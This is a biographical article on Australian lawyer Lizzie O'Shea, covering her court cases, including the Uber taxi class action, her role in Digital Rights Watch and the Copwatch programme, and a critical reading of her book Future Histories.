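# Lizzie O'Shea: human rights lawyer, author and chair of Digital Rights Watch

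## Legal training and court cases

Lizzie (Elizabeth) O'Shea is an Australian human rights lawyer and writer. She is a principal lawyer at Maurice Blackburn, a firm that acts mainly for claimants. She also chairs Digital Rights Watch, a charity she helped found in 2016 to campaign for rights such as privacy and free expression online. In her book *Future Histories* (2019), she argues that disputes about digital technology repeat older disputes about power.

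O'Shea has a Bachelor of Arts, a Bachelor of Laws with honours and a Master of Laws, according to *Elizabeth O'Shea*, her profile at the law firm Maurice Blackburn. She completed her master's at Columbia University in New York, on a scholarship to focus on human rights and corporate accountability, and then worked for a time on technology projects. She also monitored gender and racial equality at the International Labour Organisation, the United Nations agency for labour standards, in Geneva, and worked with poor prisoners on death row in the United States.

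O'Shea started at Maurice Blackburn in the social justice practice, which ran public interest litigation. These court cases aim to change a law, policy or practice affecting many people, as well as to help the client. Clients in such cases often have no money and stand to win none, so someone else has to cover the cost. In the two best-documented cases from this period, the firm did so by working pro bono (without charging the client).

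She later moved to the firm's class actions department. A class action is one court case on behalf of a group of people with similar claims against the same defendant. A lead plaintiff instructs the lawyers and may give evidence, and the court's answers to the common questions apply to everyone in the group who has not opted out. Unlike pro bono cases, class actions can attract an investor who pays the legal bills in return for a share of the proceeds. This allows several thousand taxi drivers to sue a multinational company over a few years of reduced takings, which one driver could not sensibly do alone.

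Three of O'Shea's cases have left a substantial public record. Her clients settled two and lost the third, and no court ruled for them on the main claim. They still gained a good deal, but it takes some work to tell how much of that was due to the litigation.

### Muckaty Station

Muckaty Station is a cattle property in the Northern Territory, a little over 100 kilometres north of Tennant Creek. It returned to Aboriginal ownership in 1999, and seven Aboriginal groups claim land within its 221,000 hectares, according to *Muckaty Station nuclear dump*, an explainer from the Australian public broadcaster SBS. A land trust holds the title. The Northern Land Council, an elected statutory body, acts for the owners when governments or companies want to use the land.

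In 2005 the federal government introduced legislation for a national radioactive waste site. The Council successfully lobbied for a provision that let Aboriginal landowners volunteer land for it. In 2007 it nominated about two square kilometres of Muckaty on behalf of the Lauder family, part of the Ngapa clan, whom it recognised as the traditional owners of that land. The Commonwealth promised roughly A$12 million for the community if the site went ahead.

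Other Ngapa people objected, as did members of the Milwayi, Yapa Yapa, Ngarrka and Wirntiku groups. They said that the Council had not consulted them properly, that the groups had always shared the land and that the place was sacred. In 2010 traditional owners took the dispute to the Federal Court, which had to decide whether the nomination complied with the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976. In a Guardian opinion piece, *Muckaty nuclear dump defeat is a huge victory for Aboriginal Australia* (2014), the firm wrote that the law required the Council to obtain informed consent from the people with primary spiritual responsibility for the site and to give others with an interest a chance to express their views.

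So the case depended on anthropology as much as on law. If the Lauder family alone could speak for the site, the Council had asked the right people. But the firm relied on a report by Justice Gray, the land commissioner who had worked out the ownership of Muckaty in the 1990s. It read the report as showing that people in the region make decisions about country collectively, in which case one family's consent was not enough.

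The trial opened in June 2014. Witnesses for the owners described tense, confusing meetings at which people were unsure where the dump would go or whose land it would use. Their barrister, Ron Merkel QC, argued that the anthropological report behind the nomination had changed so much that the judge should treat it as the work of lawyers, according to New Matilda's *Muckaty Mob Win Battle To Stop Nuclear Dumping Ground*. The Council's barristers cross-examined senior owners at length in Tennant Creek, and the Council's officials were due to take the stand in Darwin a few days later.

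On 19 June 2014, two weeks into a seven-week trial, the parties settled with no admission of liability. The Council withdrew the nomination, the government agreed not to act on it, and the A$12 million lapsed.

The Council's chief executive, Joe Morrison, maintained that it had made the nomination with the traditional owners' consent and after consulting other Aboriginal people with interests in the land. He rejected "utterly" the allegations of fraud and dishonesty, and argued that the applicants' own witnesses had shown the Council doing its job. He was also confident that the challenge would have failed, according to World Nuclear News' *Australian waste facility site shelved* (2014). Even the firm accepted in its opinion piece that some traditional owners had agreed to the dump.

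The owners who sued got the outcome they wanted, but because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the Council had broken the law and set no precedent for later claimants on how a land council must consult. The best evidence that the lawsuit helped stop the dump comes from Morrison, who complained that "divisive litigation" was among the pressures that had led some people to change their minds about the site. He gave divisions in the community as the reason for withdrawing. Councils, unions and environment groups had also campaigned against the dump for years, so the outcome was not due to the lawsuit alone.

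Merkel argued the case in court, and O'Shea acted for the owners as one of the firm's lawyers. The day after the settlement, she described them as "hugely relieved" in *No nuclear waste dump for Muckaty* (Lewis, 2014), which identified her as "lawyer for the traditional owners".

### Fertility Control Clinic v Melbourne City Council

The clinic case was less successful in court. The Fertility Control Clinic in East Melbourne provides reproductive health services, including abortions. The clinic complained that for more than twenty years, members of a group called the Helpers of God's Precious Infants had harassed women at its entrance, tried to block their way and made frightening and misleading statements to patients and staff.

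The clinic's lawyers sued Melbourne City Council, rather than the protesters, under Victoria's Public Health and Wellbeing Act 2008. Sections 60 and 62 require a council to take steps to remedy nuisances, though section 62 also allows for matters that are better settled privately. The council had told the clinic that only the blocking of the entrance was arguably a nuisance, and that the clinic could settle that "privately" by going to the police.

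Maurice Blackburn and the Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy organisation, ran the case together. They asked the Supreme Court of Victoria for mandamus, an order that compels a public body to perform its legal duty, and for a declaration that sending someone to the police does not amount to settling a matter privately.

Justice McDonald refused the first request on 26 August 2015 ([2015] VSC 424). The Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court declines to compel Melbourne City council to remove anti-abortionists* sets out his reasoning. A court can issue mandamus only for a "jurisdictional error", roughly a failure to do the job that the statute assigns. The judge could therefore have intervened if the council had asked itself the wrong question, but not if it had asked the right question and reached a bad answer.

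The clinic argued that the council had asked the wrong question because it had assumed that "nuisance" covered only private nuisance, or interference with somebody's land. The judge agreed that, under the Act, the word also covers public nuisance, such as annoyance or hurt to the public, but he was not persuaded that the council had thought otherwise. Blocking a doorway could be either sort of nuisance, so he could not tell from the council's reply which definition it had used. The council had considered whether the protesters' conduct was a nuisance, which was the right question, and it was legally free to make any mistake it had made in answering it.

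The clinic won its declaration. The judge held that referring the matter to the police was not "settling the matter privately", and that the council had been wrong to advise it. The declaration corrected the council's reading of the Act but did not require it to do anything about the people at the gate.

The case could also have produced a ruling on free speech. The council first argued that a broad reading of nuisance would conflict with the protesters' rights to expression and assembly under Victoria's human rights charter. The state's human rights commission intervened, arguing that the law could limit those rights where necessary to protect patients and staff. But the council abandoned its argument at trial.

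Shortly after the judgment, the Victorian Government announced safe access zones around clinics, where women could seek an abortion without harassment or intimidation. The zones took effect on 2 May 2016. In the Human Rights Law Centre's *Ensuring women can safely access reproductive health services*, the clinic's own lawyers call the lost case a "vital catalyst" for the new law. They credit the scrutiny, press coverage and evidence that the case generated, along with their lobbying of members of parliament.

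This account is plausible, but lawyers who have lost a case have an obvious reason to give it. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Fertility Control Clinic v Melbourne City Council* is more detached, although the Commission had taken part in the case and argued for the broad reading of nuisance. It records that the announcement came shortly after the decision but does not claim that one caused the other. Tasmania had introduced similar zones in 2013, so Victoria had a model to copy regardless of the ruling. Calling the case "vital" is harder to support, but it probably helped, since a judgment that existing law offers no remedy is a good argument for a new law.

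In *Clubb v Edwards*, the High Court of Australia upheld the zones, finding that they did not impermissibly burden the freedom of political communication implied in the Constitution. Maurice Blackburn again acted pro bono for the clinic. O'Shea's profile lists the clinic's cause in a single line among her social justice cases, which fits the 2015 proceedings. The profile does not mention the High Court.

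### Other social justice cases

The evidence for her part in several other cases is thinner still: a line apiece in the same profile. The firm credits her with

- acting for refugees whom the Australian government had detained;
- challenging the Australian Taxation Office's decision to deny charitable status to the organisation Aid/Watch;
- winning the right for people to protest against the building of a McDonald's restaurant in the Victorian town of Tecoma;
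- having the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal throw out an application for more poker machines in the town of Castlemaine.

The profile calls these "her cases", which shows that she worked on them but not whether she led them. Cases like these need several solicitors and usually one or two barristers, and a law firm's website is not a reliable guide to how much each lawyer contributed. It is safest to say she was one of the lawyers.

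### The Uber class action

O'Shea's largest case, a class action against Uber, began with taxi drivers. In October 2018 O'Shea, by then a senior associate at Maurice Blackburn, told the news agency AAP that the firm would file the case within weeks and that she expected it to be worth "hundreds of millions of dollars", as The New Daily (2018) reported. An outside funder would pay for it. Maurice Blackburn's *Writ* (2019), which started the case in the Supreme Court of Victoria, is dated 3 May 2019 and gives O'Shea's email address as the firm's contact.

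The lead plaintiff was Nicos Andrianakis, who owned a taxi licence, operated a cab and drove it. Jamal Salem brought a second case in 2020 as executor for her late husband Anwar, another licence owner, and on behalf of others who had taken over somebody else's claim. The two cases covered people in the taxi and hire car trade in Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia. The defendants were seven Uber companies. Uber argued that some claims were brought too late, so the firm filed three more "protective" cases in the other states.

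What had Uber done wrong, legally speaking? A business is normally free to take its rivals' customers, even if the rivals go broke. The plaintiffs therefore relied on a tort called conspiracy by unlawful means. Justice Matthews set out its elements in the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc and Others (Settlement Approval)* (2024). The plaintiffs had to show that

1. two or more of the defendants agreed or combined to commit an unlawful act;
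2. they intended to injure the plaintiffs and the group members;
3. they carried the agreement out;
4. the plaintiffs and group members lost money as a result.

The plaintiffs alleged that Uber acted unlawfully by running its UberX ride service contrary to the transport regulations between 2014 and 2017. They claimed for lost income and, for licence owners, the fall in the value of their licences. The second element, intention to injure, seems the difficult one, because a company that ignores licensing rules to win passengers may be indifferent to taxi drivers, which is not obviously the same as intending to injure them. Uber denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

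The two sides spent the first years of the case on preliminary disputes over pleadings, documents and the service of papers on overseas companies, and some of these disputes went to appeal. In July 2023 the court made a soft class closure order. It told group members to register by 2 October 2023, because neither side could sensibly negotiate without knowing how many people had claims. Anyone who neither registered nor opted out would be bound by a settlement reached before trial but would need the court's permission to share in it. By the deadline, 8,701 people had registered.

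The trial was to start on 18 March 2024. The night before, Uber agreed in principle to pay A$271.8 million, without admitting liability. Maurice Blackburn called this the fifth-largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Uber said it had already made "significant contributions" to state compensation schemes for the taxi industry, and called the dispute one of its "legacy issues".

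A class action settlement binds thousands of people who took no part in negotiating it, so a judge must approve it. Justice Matthews approved this one on 2 December 2024, finding it fair, reasonable and in the interests of the group. About 6,476 people who had missed the deadline asked to share in the money. She admitted 140 of them and found that the others had not shown it would be unfair to hold them to the deadline.

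The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Summary of judgment* (2024) lists deductions of A$38.7 million to Maurice Blackburn for legal costs, A$81.54 million to the litigation funder, Harbour, and A$220,000 to the plaintiffs and sample group members for their work on the case. That leaves about A$151 million, or 56 per cent of the total, before interest and distribution costs. An even split would give each registered person or business roughly A$17,000, though actual payments will vary with the type and number of claims.

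The judge thought Harbour's 30 per cent was at the "higher end" but allowed it, according to Maurice Blackburn's note on the judgment. Harbour had spent A$35.2 million over six years on a hard-fought case, and its insurance covered only part of what it might have owed if the plaintiffs had lost. An independent, court-appointed costs specialist found the legal costs proportionate to the work.

The settlement scheme uses a formula for most claims, so people in identical positions receive identical sums and nobody has to produce financial records to prove a loss. Maurice Blackburn had estimated that assessing everyone individually would cost A$50 million to A$55 million and take about three years. The formula is cheaper, but as of its September 2026 update the firm had still paid nothing to group members. It was checking about 26,000 claims from about 8,700 registrants, had finished most of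 the eligibility decisions for drivers, and was still sending about 14,000 notices about licence claims. It hoped to begin payments in early 2027, nearly three years after Uber agreed to pay.

O'Shea was a leader of the case, though not the only one. She spoke for it before it was filed and was the contact on the writ, and the firm's profile describes her as leading it. By the end, its public face was Michael Donelly, another principal lawyer at the firm. He made the firm's statement on the settlement and swore the affidavits supporting its approval. The Legal 500's *Michael Donelly*, a directory entry, lists the case among those he assisted in.

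The profile is partly out of date. It still describes her as "currently leading" the action against Uber, which settled in 2024, but it also has newer material, including a 2026 listing for civil rights law by the legal directory Best Lawyers and her election as a fellow of the Australian Academy of Law. A Lawyers Weekly notice for one of the firm's symposiums also introduces her as a principal lawyer there and as chair of Digital Rights Watch. She very probably still held the post in late 2026, although neither page has a date that would confirm it.

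## How she came to technology politics

O'Shea moved to New York in August 2015 to start her master's at Columbia, the same month the Supreme Court of Victoria ruled on the clinic case. The date of her move comes from *I-House Ones to Watch*, a profile by International House, the residence where she lived. Her scholarship was for human rights and corporate accountability, which does not necessarily lead to technology, since a lawyer might study the same subject to sue mining companies.

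O'Shea's degree at Columbia may have helped to turn her towards technology, but she took up the subject before she finished it. By February 2016, about six months after she arrived, she was on the founding board of Digital Rights Watch. Biographies usually put the degree first. Policy Forum's *Lizzie O'Shea*, for instance, describes her as finishing at Columbia and "subsequently" working on digital projects.

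O'Shea's work in Melbourne had partly prepared her for technology politics. Her clients had included protesters and people "unfairly targeted by national security legislation", according to WITNESS, an American organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. She had also produced and hosted a current affairs programme on community television, and she chaired Right Now, a human rights media organisation, from 2012 to 2015.

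In the International House profile, O'Shea does not connect her national security clients to her campaign against state surveillance. She jokes that she is not a "lawyer's lawyer" and describes her fellow law students as career-minded and alike in outlook. She preferred breakfast with the journalists and musicians. Her aim was to go home and "broaden the horizons of politics and public discussion", which explains why she wanted an audience outside the courts but not why she chose technology.

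### The metadata retention scheme

Digital Rights Watch formed in response to the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Amendment (Data Retention) Act, which the federal parliament passed in March 2015. The Act requires phone and internet companies to keep metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. When someone rings a friend on a mobile, the phone company must record the two numbers, the time, the length of the call and roughly where the phone was, but not what anyone said. Internet providers must record which internet address they gave a customer and when, but not which websites the customer visited.

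Companies must keep most of these records for two years, and some account details for two years after the customer leaves. The agencies that can ask for the records include the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, the federal and state police, anti-corruption commissions and a few regulators. They do not normally need a warrant, because an authorised officer inside the agency can approve the request. The main exception is that an agency must get a warrant if it wants to identify a journalist's source.

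The government pointed out that agencies could already ask for any records the companies held. It worried that companies were keeping fewer records, since a business that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to log each call. Investigators use metadata early on to find suspects and rule people out, often before they have enough evidence to justify a more intrusive step such as a phone tap. The government's best answer to the complaint that the scheme covers everybody is that investigators cannot know in advance whose records they will need.

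Tim Singleton Norton, the charity's first chair, called it a "national warrantless mass surveillance program" in Digital Rights Watch's *Annual Report 2016*. That phrase contains two objections, that nobody independent checks the requests and that the program collects records on millions of people whom no one suspects of anything. A warrant requirement would address only the first. The charity pursued both, lobbying for more oversight by judges and planning a campaign called "Get a Warrant!" to repeal the laws altogether.

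The complaint about oversight soon looked stronger. Digital Rights Watch's *Annual Report 2017* records that in April 2017 the charity responded to reports that federal police had accessed a journalist's metadata without a warrant. If even the law's special protection for journalists could fail, it was harder to trust agencies to police their own requests for everyone else's metadata.

The same month, the charity declared 13 April, the deadline for companies to comply fully, "Get a VPN Day". A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a customer's internet traffic through another company's server. This makes online activity harder to trace to the customer, but it does not stop a phone company from recording calls.

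For the Melbourne Writers Festival that August, Gillian Triggs, a former president of the Australian Human Rights Commission, gave the charity a log of one day's calls, emails, social media and other online interactions. The charity used it to work out her home city, details of her age, and confidential details of coming speeches and board meetings. The demonstration was dramatic and effective, but it was an imperfect test of the scheme because the log included data that the law does not require companies to keep, such as social media activity.

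O'Shea has since argued more broadly, in *Protecting democracy in an increasingly digital world* (O'Shea, 2026), that metadata retention repurposed surveillance capitalism for the state. Surveillance capitalism is the business of making money by collecting and exploiting personal information. Her description is only partly right. The state did rely on records that companies made for commercial reasons, but the government wanted a law because companies were ceasing to keep some of them. Her argument also dates from a decade after the charity began, so it is not good evidence of why she joined.

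### Founding Digital Rights Watch

The charity grew out of a meeting in the offices of ThoughtWorks Australia, a software consultancy. Norton recalled in Digital Rights Watch's annual report for 2020 that academics, technology experts and activists gathered there to work together against the new retention laws. He does not name them, so it is unclear whether O'Shea, who was living in New York from August 2015, attended. The group had a list of partner organisations by December 2015 and incorporated as a non-profit association in February 2016.

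Australia already had groups doing this work. *Defending Digital Rights in Australia* (2016), Digital Rights Watch's slides for the technology and human rights conference RightsCon, lists Electronic Frontiers Australia, the Australian Privacy Foundation, the consumer group CHOICE and several others, but says there was "nothing bringing them together". Digital Rights Watch was to be their umbrella organisation, lobbying parliament, running public campaigns and monitoring how new laws worked in practice. Its interests extended well beyond metadata to copyright, website blocking, facial recognition and the rules for social media companies.

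The slides end with O'Shea's name and Twitter handle as the contact. The charity presented at the conference in California that spring, and she probably gave the talk, since she was the board member living in the United States.

The first board had seven members:

- Tim Singleton Norton, the chair, who ran campaigns for Save the Children Australia;
- Nicolas Suzor, the deputy chair, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology;
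- Suzy Wood, the secretary, a fellow of an intellectual property research programme at the same university;
- Chris Berg, of the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank;
- Amy Gray, a freelance journalist;
- Nick Jaffe, who had founded the Privacy Workshop;
- Lizzie O'Shea, whom the slides describe as a human rights lawyer specialising in public interest litigation.

This was a politically mixed group. A free-market think tank and the Australian Greens, whose senator Scott Ludlam supported the charity, could both object to the government storing everyone's phone records, though they would agree on little else.

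The charity was also small. At the end of 2016 it had 63 members, 414 supporters who had taken some action with it, and 523 email subscribers. It claimed a media reach of 2.6 million, but that figure is the combined audience of the outlets that ran its stories, not the number of people who noticed them. It missed its funding target and so could not hire the staff it had planned. Four volunteers handled media, partnerships and policy. A year later it had 92 members and only seven more supporters.

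The clearest success of the first year concerned the 2016 census. The charity objected to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' plan to retain people's names and addresses, and after the census website failed on census night, it organised an open letter calling for an inquiry. The Senate set one up. Digital Rights Watch (2017) presents the inquiry as a result of its campaign. That probably gives too much credit to a group with 63 members, since the website failure alone gave senators a reason to investigate. The letter may still have helped to put privacy on the agenda as well as the failure.

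The annual report acknowledged that lobbying was often reactive and lacked a sustained strategy. The board, which included a public interest litigator, also hoped to challenge metadata retention in court, but did not manage to in either of its first two years. By the end of 2017 it said this was because Australian courts made it hard for outside groups to intervene in a case.

### WITNESS and Copwatch

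O'Shea then joined WITNESS for six months as its first Video as Evidence Fellow, funded by a Public Interest Law Fellowship from Columbia. According to her firm's biography, she was there in 2016 and 2017. The fellowship was probably Columbia's most direct contribution to her move into technology politics, since it paid for her to work on technology full time.

Her job was to help activists and lawyers make footage more useful as evidence. A video that persuades viewers online can still fail in court if nobody can show when and where it was filmed, or that it is complete. WITNESS produced a field guide with checklists and case studies for dealing with these problems.

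She took the idea back to Australia as Copwatch, a programme to teach Aboriginal people how to film the police. She ran the pilot with the National Justice Project, a non-profit legal service whose board she had joined in 2016. A Davis Projects for Peace grant supported the pilot. Her firm's biography dates the grant to 2016, but International House dates it to 2017. The later date is more likely, because she received the grant through International House and the first workshop took place on 21 August 2017.

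That workshop, in Broken Hill in the far west of New South Wales, was for Aboriginal young people. Des Jones, who chaired the Murdi Paaki Regional Assembly, said that police seemed to be targeting local Aboriginal children and had answered complaints with a "cut and paste response", according to the National Justice Project's *Copwatch* (2017). Workshops in Redfern, Alice Springs and Kalgoorlie followed.

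O'Shea described the programme in the magazine Overland. Participants learned the law on recording police, how to film effectively and how to share footage safely. The organisers also wanted to build a network of people who could trust one another with videos and campaign plans. Safety mattered because a recording can be evidence against the person in it as well as against an officer. Many children were already filming the police, so the programme aimed to help them do it with less risk.

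One of O'Shea's examples comes from the United States. Police arrested Kianga Mwamba while she was filming another arrest, then charged her with assault. The footage disappeared from her phone, but she had an automatic copy online, without which it would have been her word against the officers'. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she later settled a civil claim for US$60,000.

George Newhouse, the project's principal solicitor, argued at the launch that filming police would help because everyone behaves better on camera. O'Shea was more doubtful, noting that a recent study of body cameras had found no effect on police behaviour, though officers can switch off those cameras but not a bystander's phone. She thought the main purpose of filming was to convince other Australians that there was a problem. She cited a 2016 poll in which 72 per cent of them trusted the police, while Aboriginal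 people at the workshops, especially children, kept saying that nobody believed them.

Her version is easier to defend because it does not depend on the police changing their behaviour when they see a phone. Newhouse made much the same point in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Film the Police*, observing that the prime minister called a royal commission into the Don Dale youth detention centre only after shocking images from inside it became public.

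Sixteen more groups had asked for workshops by the launch, and O'Shea later said twenty communities were interested. The National Justice Project added a phone app in 2018, according to LSJ's *The right to film police misconduct*, and relaunched the programme about five years after the pilot.

The evidence that it worked is weaker. In *Re-booting the CopWatch police accountability app*, the National Justice Project argues that some of its clients might not have won accountability in court without video. Newhouse has also pointed to a case in Western Australia, reported in SBS's *'Entitled to film'*. Police said that an Aboriginal teenager had "collided" with an unmarked police car, then had to defend that wording when a second video came out. These cases are good evidence that footage matters, but they do not show that the training produced it, and people were filming the police on their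 phones long before there were workshops on it. Judging the training would require knowing how often participants went on to film the police and what happened to their complaints.

### Becoming chair

Norton stepped down as chair in March 2020 after four years, and O'Shea took over. In *An introduction from DRW's new Chairperson* (O'Shea, 2020), she called herself "a founding board member" and credited Norton with helping to start the organisation. The charity's 2020 annual report also calls O'Shea a founding board member, and Norton the "Founding Chair".

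She has since described her role less carefully. In a 2026 interview with Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, she referred to Digital Rights Watch as "the organization I founded and I chair", and the introduction calls her "the founder". She was one of at least seven founders. The charity also uses the word loosely. Its *Our People* describes Tom Sulston as a co-founder, although he was not on the 2016 board.

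Her priorities in 2020 were ending facial recognition technology and continuing the campaign to repeal Australia's encryption laws. She also planned work with local councils and "crypto-parties", where people learn to use privacy tools. These plans reflected a complaint about the constitution. She wrote that Australia was the only developed country without a bill of rights, and that its politicians too often made laws that concentrated power in the surveillance state and the technology industry. Victoria has a human rights charter, as the clinic case showed, but a state charter cannot block a federal law on metadata or encryption.

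Her other objective was to make the charity financially sustainable, which the board had failed to do in its first two years, and she asked readers to become monthly donors. The charity has made some progress. By July 2026 it listed two campaigners on its staff, with Sulston as head of policy and deputy chair. O'Shea was still chair, and there is no sign that she has stepped down since.

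## Future Histories and her journalism

Verso published *Future Histories* in 2019, the year before O'Shea became chair of Digital Rights Watch. Its subtitle refers to lessons about digital technology from Ada Lovelace, a nineteenth-century English mathematician; Tom Paine, a revolutionary pamphleteer; and the Paris Commune, the radical government that ran Paris for about ten weeks in 1871.

*Future Histories* argues that technology is a human creation with a human history. In a speech in October 2026, O'Shea said she had wanted to stop people talking about it as a "divine or ghostly phenomenon" that imposes itself on society. Somebody decided how a news feed or a facial recognition system would work, and could have decided differently. People argued about who should hold that kind of power long before computers existed, so she thinks their arguments can help with today's debates.

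O'Shea calls this kind of history a "usable past", according to New Books Network's *Lizzie O'Shea, "Future Histories"*, the summary for an interview about the book. With that phrase, she openly admits that she chooses examples for their use to people who want to change things. That is reasonable in a political book, but examples chosen for their usefulness are weaker evidence of how things generally go.

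The table of contents on LibraryCat, an online library catalogue, shows how she applies the method. Most of the eleven chapter titles pair a claim about technology with a piece of history that supports it. In one, she uses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon to support the claim that people need "digital self-determination" as well as privacy.

### The Thames Marine Police

The third chapter, "Digital Surveillance Cannot Make Us Safe", takes its evidence from the London docks in the 1790s. Merchants there were losing stock to dock workers, who thought they had a right to top up their wages by taking some of the cargo.

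Patrick Colquhoun, a merchant and magistrate, wrote to the London Society of West India Planters and Merchants to propose a police office that would prevent "River Plunder". According to Moore's *Protecting the Property of Slavers*, the society's committee considered his letter on 23 January 1798, and the Marine Police Office opened at Wapping on 2 July. The merchants pooled their money to pay for it. O'Shea names two other men behind the proposal, the magistrate John Harriott and the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

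Colquhoun theorized that people steal less when they expect someone to catch them. He wrote that "the dread of the existing power of immediate detection" restrains them, along with the certainty of punishment. A fairly small number of officers could therefore control a large workforce more cheaply than walls and locks could. O'Shea calls the experiment a "raging success" that greatly reduced the merchants' losses. Two years later the state took it over, so the public paid for a force the merchants had wanted.

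O'Shea concludes that the police understand safety as preserving social order rather than reducing harm. She also argues that over the last two centuries, governments have repeatedly responded with more policing when new technology disrupted people's lives. She warns that if police and intelligence agencies decide what it means to be safe, they will use technology in increasingly oppressive ways.

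Historians support most of her story but would change some details. Quinn (2021), in *Bentham on Preventive Police*, writes that Bentham helped Colquhoun in 1798 and 1799 by drafting bills to regularise the new office and set up a central police board. Bentham recognised Colquhoun as the "author of the system", which makes Bentham more its legal draftsman than its co-inventor. The West India Committee (2020), the successor to the merchants' society, describes the force as a partnership with the government from the beginning. This fits O'Shea's description of a collaboration between industry and the state, but makes the later takeover less of a break.

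O'Shea also calls the Marine Police the first modern police force, as does *Smoke Poetics* (2026), an article on the writing and unrest around it. Moore makes the narrower claim that it became England's first police force funded by central government, which is easier to defend. Paris had a lieutenant-general of police from 1667, magistrates at Bow Street in London were paying officers to catch thieves by the 1750s, and Dublin had a uniformed, salaried force from 1786. The Marine Police was first only under a fairly particular definition of "modern". O'Shea's argument doesn't depend on this claim, since she is concerned with who set up the force and whom it watched.

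The history supports her on that point. Moore adds that the West India planters were slavers, so the officers at Wapping were protecting the profits of slavery as well as controlling the people who unloaded the ships. He is arguing for the abolition of the police, but readers can accept his account of who paid without sharing that aim. Coal workers rioted outside the office in October 1798, a few months after it opened, so at least some of the people under its supervision saw it as their enemy.

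The example is odd evidence for the chapter's title claim that surveillance cannot make people safe, because by O'Shea's own account the surveillance worked, in that the merchants lost less of their property. (Colquhoun wrote much of the evidence for this while he was seeking public money, so it should be treated with some caution.) The example better supports a more modest claim, that surveillance serves whoever decides what to watch for. Nobody with money had asked the officers to check whether employers were paying dock workers properly, though they could have done so.

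The link to technology is also weak. Merchants hired the Marine Police to patrol in boats and stop theft, not to deal with the effects of a new machine. The industrial revolution was under way, but that does not show it caused the policing. One force on one river cannot establish a pattern lasting two centuries either, though it might be a good first example if O'Shea could add enough others.

### Car safety and biased software

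O'Shea's history of the car industry fits its lesson better. She tells it in *Technology Is as Biased as Its Makers* (O'Shea, 2019), an extract that the website Longreads adapted from the book. In the early 1960s American carmakers blamed crashes on drivers. The president of General Motors told a safety congress in 1961 that it was "defeatism and wishful thinking" to concentrate on making collisions harmless. The lawyer and consumer activist Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that the companies' designs were killing people.

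O'Shea's main example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire in a rear-end collision. A plastic buffer costing about a dollar would have reduced the danger. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Los Angeles freeway and burst into flames after a collision at around 30 miles an hour. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered permanent burns. A jury awarded him US$126 million, which the trial judge reduced, and in 1978 Ford recalled every Pinto it had built between 1971 and 1976.

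She uses the case to argue that companies should be responsible for harm they could have prevented through better design, even when someone else is driving. As a digital equivalent, she cites a study by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who searched for her name on Google and saw an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested. Sweeney had no criminal record. She found that advertisements suggesting an arrest appeared more often with names associated with black people, whether or not the advertiser held an arrest record for the name.

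This could happen without anyone at Google intending it. An advertiser can supply several versions of an advertisement. Google's system shows them equally often at first, then gradually favours whichever version gets more clicks. If users are more likely to click on the word "arrested" when it appears beside a black person's name, the system will show it beside such names more often. O'Shea accepts that Google is not entirely responsible for the prejudice behind the clicks. But Google built the system, profits from the clicks and is in the best position to notice the problem.

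Her remedy is "crash testing for artificial intelligence". Independent experts would test products before release and investigate failures, and public agencies would set standards and certify programs. She also wants companies to test products on a wider range of people, and she wants anyone adversely affected by an automated decision to have a right of appeal.

O'Shea wants criminal courts to treat a program like an expert witness, whose assumptions the other side can challenge. She describes defence lawyers in New York who could not get the code for a DNA analysis program. They reverse-engineered it with the help of interns and forensic experts, and the judge then excluded the evidence. Few defendants have lawyers with the time to do that, which is a good argument for opening the code.

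O'Shea acknowledges that the regulator changed its usual crash test for the Pinto. It raised the speed, weighted the other car so that it would hit the fuel tank, and switched on the headlights as a possible source of ignition. Ford therefore failed a test that it could not have known about and that other companies did not face. O'Shea takes this as a reason to keep updating standards as knowledge improves. That is sensible, but it does not address the unfairness to Ford, which the regulator could have avoided by announcing the new test and applying it to every company.

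Bias is also harder to test for than whether a car catches fire, because people disagree about what makes a parole program fair. One test is whether a given risk score means the same chance of reoffending for every racial group. Another is whether the program wrongly labels people as dangerous equally often in each group. If the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program generally cannot pass both. A regulator would have to choose between the tests, and O'Shea's proposal does not specify how.

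### Paine, the Paris Commune and Elon Musk

O'Shea turns to Thomas Paine for ideas about sharing wealth and taking part in public life. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed compensation to the rest of the population. He wanted a tax on inheritances to pay everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50. O'Shea asks whether his ideas about redistribution can guide debates over digital access, according to New Books Network.

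Deane Barker writes in his review of *Future Histories* that O'Shea supports a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money. Both resemble Paine's scheme. The comparison between data and land is imperfect, because one person's farm keeps others off the field, whereas any number of companies can copy the same data. It still has some merit, since much of the value of a platform's data comes from the millions of people who contributed to it.

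The Paris Commune is O'Shea's model of democracy. She told York that she wanted to revive "concrete democracy", in which people take part in decisions themselves instead of leaving them to representatives. She admires the Commune's union of women and its attempts to rethink even clothes and furniture, and she believes digital technology could help people organise in this way again. The Commune is decent evidence that ordinary people can start to run a city together, but the French army crushed it after about ten weeks, so it is poor evidence that they can keep doing so.

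O'Shea also told York about Gustave Courbet, a leader of the Commune's artists, whose nude *The Origin of the World* Facebook removed from a schoolteacher's page. She thought the removal showed how Mark Zuckerberg's platforms quietly change people's sense of what is acceptable. But Courbet painted the picture in 1866, five years before the Commune, so the story is about Facebook rather than the Commune.

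The chapter on the Commune warns against "technological utopianism" and criticises Elon Musk as an example. New Books Network summarises O'Shea's view of him as "not a visionary but a throwback to Victorian-era utopians". Her point is political. Although his rockets may be new, rich men have long planned to found better societies elsewhere, and Musk's wealth gives him no special right to decide how other people should live. This is a fair criticism of his politics, though it doesn't bear on the quality of his engineering.

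### Reception and her later view

In 2020 the Victorian Premier's Literary Awards shortlisted O'Shea's *Future Histories*. Reviewers mostly enjoyed it, including some who disagreed with it.
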